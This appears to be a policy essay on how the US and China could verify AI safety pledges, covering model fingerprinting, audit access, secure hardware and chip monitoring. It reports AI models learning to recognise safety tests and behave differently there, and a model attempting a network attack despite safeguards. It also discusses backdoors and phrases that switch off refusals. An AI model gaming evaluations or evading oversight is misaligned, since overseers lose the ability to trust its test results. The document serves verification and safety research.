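Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the test does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company. It does show that foreign testers can produce useful results in the days before a company releases the weights, which are its last chance to change its mind. A modest agreement could reserve a few of those days for foreign testers, especially when a company delays the weights for safety reasons, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

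Even careful testers get different scores for the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24 per cent in the joint evaluation two weeks later. If a treaty banned the release of any model scoring above 23 per cent, GLM-5.2 would have been allowed under the first result and banned under the second. Estimates of overall ability also vary. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. These estimates depend on which tests each party chooses, so they can differ even if both are honest.

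The inspectors should also test the model in several languages, because it might refuse a dangerous request in one and answer it in another. CAISI found Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese, though that finding concerns political answers, not dangerous requests.

China would be unlikely to accept CAISI as a neutral inspector. When NIST published the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The centre's new name uses President Trump's preferred term, and its mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Chinese researchers can rerun CAISI's public benchmarks on the same open weights, which is a good check on bias, but they cannot rerun its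 private tests, which include the 30 malicious requests.

Testing also goes the other way. Concordia AI monitors risks in Western as well as Chinese models. But outsiders have only black-box access to the leading American models unless the developers give them more. American inspectors therefore have a considerable advantage, which Chinese negotiators might well want to correct before agreeing to anything further.

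### Is it the same model?

A successful test is of little use if the company serves a different model to the public. With open weights, inspectors can compare the fingerprint of the published file with that of the copy they tested. But the company runs its own service on its own computers, and outsiders cannot see which file those computers use. CAISI had to decide which compressed version of GLM-5.2 to test based on what Z.ai seemed to be serving.

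This problem also exists outside China. *Silent Updates* (2026) compared AI providers' disclosures and found that none documents a way for outsiders to confirm that the model behind the service is the one in the evaluation report. Anthropic does better than most because its recent model names refer to fixed versions, but customers still have to trust that they are getting the version named. Changing the hidden instructions or filters around a model can also change what it refuses, even if its weights stay the same.

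Researchers have found ways to identify a model from its answers alone. *Forty Questions* (2026) builds on a survey that asked 105 models to name a colour, a fruit and other things in one word, eight times per question. A model may repeatedly give an unusual answer, such as "petrichor" where most others say "lavender". *Forty Questions* used such patterns to check 96 online services and matched 92 to the model they claimed to offer. Of the other four, one was serving a different model, one had a setting that could explain the mismatch, and two remained unresolved.

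*One Token Is Enough* (2026) turns the idea into a procedure. The inspectors first ask a trusted copy of the model a set of questions many times and record how often it gives each answer. They then ask the live service the same questions and calculate

s = average of D(pᵢ, qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two sets of answer frequencies for question i, and D measures how much they differ. With logarithms to base 2, D runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no overlap. If the trusted copy answers "42" 80 per cent of the time and "37" the other 20 per cent, while the service does the reverse, D is about 0.28. The inspectors accept the company's claim if s is below a chosen threshold. A low threshold would raise false alarms about honest companies, and a high one would let more substitutes through.

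Such methods have caught substitutions. *KBF* (2026), which uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, found that 7 of 28 reseller services were inconsistent with the models they claimed to sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), services that unofficial resellers sold as DeepSeek-Chat gave answers that differed from the official model's in nearly every comparison. Some differences may not be due to substitution, because hosts can run the same weights in different ways. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing repeated answers with those of a reference copy before claiming that two services run the same model.

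The methods are weaker against a careful developer than against a careless reseller. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) traced an unnamed model, Ox Alpha, to Z.ai's GLM family before its official identification. One clue was that, for each of five test texts, its token count differed from those of two known GLM models by exactly 75. Ox Alpha turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a completely new architecture but the same tokenizer as its relatives, so the token counts had identified the family but not the exact model.

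To check the sample pledge, inspectors need to know the exact version of the model, because a company could retrain it to be more helpful to hackers without much changing its answers to unrelated questions, such as what its favourite colour is. The company could also recognise the inspectors' accounts and send their questions to a safer model. Inspectors could reduce that risk by using ordinary accounts at random times, but to detect retraining they would need to repeat the refusal test or find a way to fingerprint the weights on the live service.

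### Would it refuse if it did not expect a test?

Even if the inspectors have the right model, they may not see how it normally behaves. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Over 100 experts contributed to the report. China nominated a representative to its advisory panel, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers. American and Chinese experts would therefore have a common starting point on this problem.

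Chinese models have also learned to recognise safety tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months they went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the finding comes from Neo Research, and the models include Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The written reasoning of DeepSeek's model included a remark that a test scenario was probably fictional, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

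A model could pass even 3 million trials if it refused every request that looked like a test, and still answer 1 per cent of real dangerous requests. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the test results with real use. Chinese rules already require generative AI services to keep logs, and inspectors could sample them for dangerous requests that the model answered. Users would have good reason to object to a foreign government reading their conversations, so a program would have to do the sampling and report only the totals.

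Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that only questioning a model is an unreliable way to find unusual failures, such as backdoors. With white-box access, which includes the model's weights, inspectors can search for failures more efficiently, examine the model's internal activity, and retrain it briefly to see whether it has hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, methods and internal test results, to help them decide what to look for.

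*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests are the minimum for any useful audit. They work on any model, reveal less about its design, and measure what it does. The paper also claims that their results are sure to match the model's behaviour in practice, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one. Black-box access is still a good minimum for a first agreement because companies would lose little by granting it.

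Interpretability could be most useful here. Inspectors might find a feature that is active when a model treats a request as a test, suppress it, and ask the dangerous questions again. If the model then answered, its earlier refusals would be suspect. Continued refusals would be only slightly reassuring, because the inspectors might have suppressed the wrong feature or only one of several.

### Sealed hardware and neutral data centres

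A company with private weights will not want to give them to a foreign government, and the inspectors will not want to give the company their questions. Secure hardware could keep both the weights and the questions private. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) describes a system in which the company loads its model into a sealed part of a processor, and the auditor loads the test program and the questions. The processor runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. Users can later check that the model they are talking to is the one that passed.

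This would help confirm that the company deployed the tested model and has not replaced it, which black-box methods are worst at checking. It would not help with a model that recognises when it is being tested, because the hardware would accurately report the misleading score.

Both sides would also have to trust the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese and American inspectors would therefore each have reason to doubt the other country's chips.

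Harack and colleagues propose an alternative that uses simpler devices on the network connections between chips. The two countries could build these devices together or test them thoroughly, because they do not need the most advanced manufacturing. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

1. The devices record a short code for the data that passes through the company's data centre, including the model, without revealing the data.
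2. The company later brings the model to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
3. The neutral data centre checks that the model matches the recorded code.
4. It runs the inspectors' secret tests and releases only the results.

The devices might take only several months to develop, according to Harack and colleagues, but using them at scale requires more research. Their overall estimates show how far off this is:

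| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

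The sample pledge belongs in the fourth row if the company runs the model in its own data centres. The pledge on military decisions that Bessent described in November belongs in the last row and would be much harder to verify.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run. Their 2025 paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six largely independent ways to check what a country does with thousands of AI chips over several months. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work.

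Combining several methods means a company would have to defeat all of them to cheat. If it trained a secret model, for example, it might falsify its computing records but forget the electricity meter, or an engineer might report it. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, so governments could start with it, but it depends on people being willing to take the risk. Baker and colleagues consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own state, which would be a serious problem in China and perhaps elsewhere. They also warn that the technical methods could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

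### What rivals could work on together

Governments might fear that joint research would help the other side. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider four dangers of cooperation: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on research into verification and shared safety procedures than on computing infrastructure or evaluations.

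They reason that checking a known claim reveals less than discovering something new. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a company used does not help anyone build a better model, but a joint test for biological weapons might require experts to share dangerous knowledge.

Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing belongs partly to the harder category. Starting with methods for confirming a model's identity might be safer, since neither country would have to discuss what its models can do. One side might hide a flaw in a shared method so that it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

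This kind of cooperation has precedents. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, because an accidental launch would have been a disaster for both. The two countries later tested nuclear verification methods together. Chinese researchers have also supported work on AI verification. Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, another Tsinghua scholar, joined the 2024 Venice statement, which Harack and colleagues cite as evidence that this work is needed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) similarly argues that trusted and confidential ways to check claims could help prevent an AI arms race.

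### What China already has

China's existing rules and research would give inspectors some of what they need:

| What exists | How it could help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model filings | Identify the company, the service and the filing date | A fingerprint of the weights |
| Self-assessments under the national standard | Include a refusal test with a minimum size and a pass mark | Independent questions and separate scores for dangerous requests |
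| Inspection powers | Let officials demand information on data and algorithms, and technical support | A way to share findings abroad, and authority over purely internal models |
| Interpretability tools | Let researchers examine Qwen models and find neurons involved in refusing | Evidence that the tools can detect deception in the largest models |
| Open weights | Let any government test a model without permission | Evidence about the company's own service |

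The refusal test comes close to the sample pledge. But a model that only just met the 95 per cent pass mark would, at the same rate, answer 5 million of 100 million similar requests. Even a perfect result on the minimum sample of 300 would only indicate that the failure rate was below about 1 per cent.

In July 2026, Chinese officials began building a new safety benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark would be useful to a foreign inspector if it gave separate scores for dangerous abilities and named the exact version of each model.

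A few changes to the existing procedure would make a large difference. The CAC could ask for a weight fingerprint with each filing and a new one after every update. This idea would be familiar to Chinese regulators, since the central bank's standard already calls for a signature or checksum on training data. Companies could also report their refusal results by type of risk. They could do all this without revealing their weights, but it would not yet prove which weights their services actually run.

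### Would China's rules make a good starting point?

The practical reason to build on the existing rules is that China already has an agency that knows which companies offer AI to the public, receives their test results and can demand more information. Some countries would have to create such an agency before they could take part in an agreement. The head of TC260's AI safety group is also interested in mutual recognition of test results.

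This is reasonable for administrative purposes, but companies do not have to file models they use only internally, so the records may not include the most dangerous model.

Critics can also object that the system informs only the Chinese state. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. For only nine models were results published at or before launch. The companies may have tested many of the others privately and told the regulator, but a foreign government would still have to trust the regulator, which has an interest in the success of Chinese companies.

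The objection is correct about the present system, but information that goes only to a government can still be useful in an agreement between governments. Nuclear inspections rely partly on countries' own accounts of their nuclear material, which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's tools might suit AI. Under a similar arrangement, the CAC could keep a record of tested models and their fingerprints, and foreign inspectors could check a random sample.

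The difficult part is proving that the record is honest and complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, leaves open how China and the United States would each confirm that the other was properly enforcing the rules at home. The CAC's duty of confidentiality is another obstacle, though an agreement between the two governments could probably authorise limited sharing.

Open weights weaken the criticism further. American testers learned a good deal about GLM-5.2 without help from the Chinese government, and more than they could have learned from the model's filing. If Beijing restricted open releases, foreign governments would depend much more on what Chinese regulators chose to share.

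### Is interpretability good enough to count as evidence?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives good reasons for caution. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could tell different types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Experts on both sides could repeat the measurement and agree on what it meant. Mechanistic interpretability has no comparable test, and the paper finds that interpretability methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

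For example, a Chinese company might show inspectors the neurons that make its model refuse requests, and demonstrate that the model becomes dangerous without them. The inspectors still could not conclude that these neurons would work on every request.

Inspectors can use evidence from an interpretability tool to decide what to test, even if it doesn't prove anything by itself. If the tool led them to a phrase that switched off the model's refusals, they could type the phrase along with a dangerous request. If the model answered, nobody would need to trust the tool.

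The same reasoning applies to American fears about Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If that is right, white-box research on open Chinese models is one of the better ways to look for such differences, and tools like Alibaba's make it easier. American researchers should not rely on Alibaba's tools alone, since a company could in principle design them to miss something, but they can train their own tools on the same weights.

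Joint research would probably be more useful than an early attempt to write interpretability into a treaty. For instance, each country could hide a backdoor in a small model and challenge the other to find it. This would show how often the methods succeed, which inspectors would need to know before relying on them.

### Should inspectors check the chips instead?

Some researchers would prioritize monitoring computing hardware over companies' disclosures. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which can be counted and are harder to hide than a file. Inspectors who know where the chips are and how they are being used might also notice a secret model, which no filing or chatbot test would reveal. For an agreement that limited the training of more powerful models, this monitoring would clearly matter more than the CAC's registry.

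Governments could begin with simple checks, such as estimating where a chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how trusted servers at known locations could do this by timing the chip's replies. It presents export controls as an opportunity to test methods that countries might later use for broader agreements. The technical case is good, but China may object to a system first used to enforce American restrictions.

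According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), more ambitious proposals need both chips that can measure their own use and mathematical proof that a company followed the rules in training, and neither yet exists in a form that governments could rely on. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate, from a single analysis, that inspectors could detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It adds that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may become obstacles before the technology does.

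Counting chips would also do little to check the sample pledge. A company can weaken a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing power it used for training, and chip use would look the same whether the model was refusing hackers or helping them. Once the weights are public, people can also run the model on machines that inspectors don't monitor.

Hardware would be more useful for this pledge if it confirmed which weights the company's service was running. The inspectors would still have to decide what to ask the model, but American and Chinese testers could begin to discuss that without waiting for new chips.
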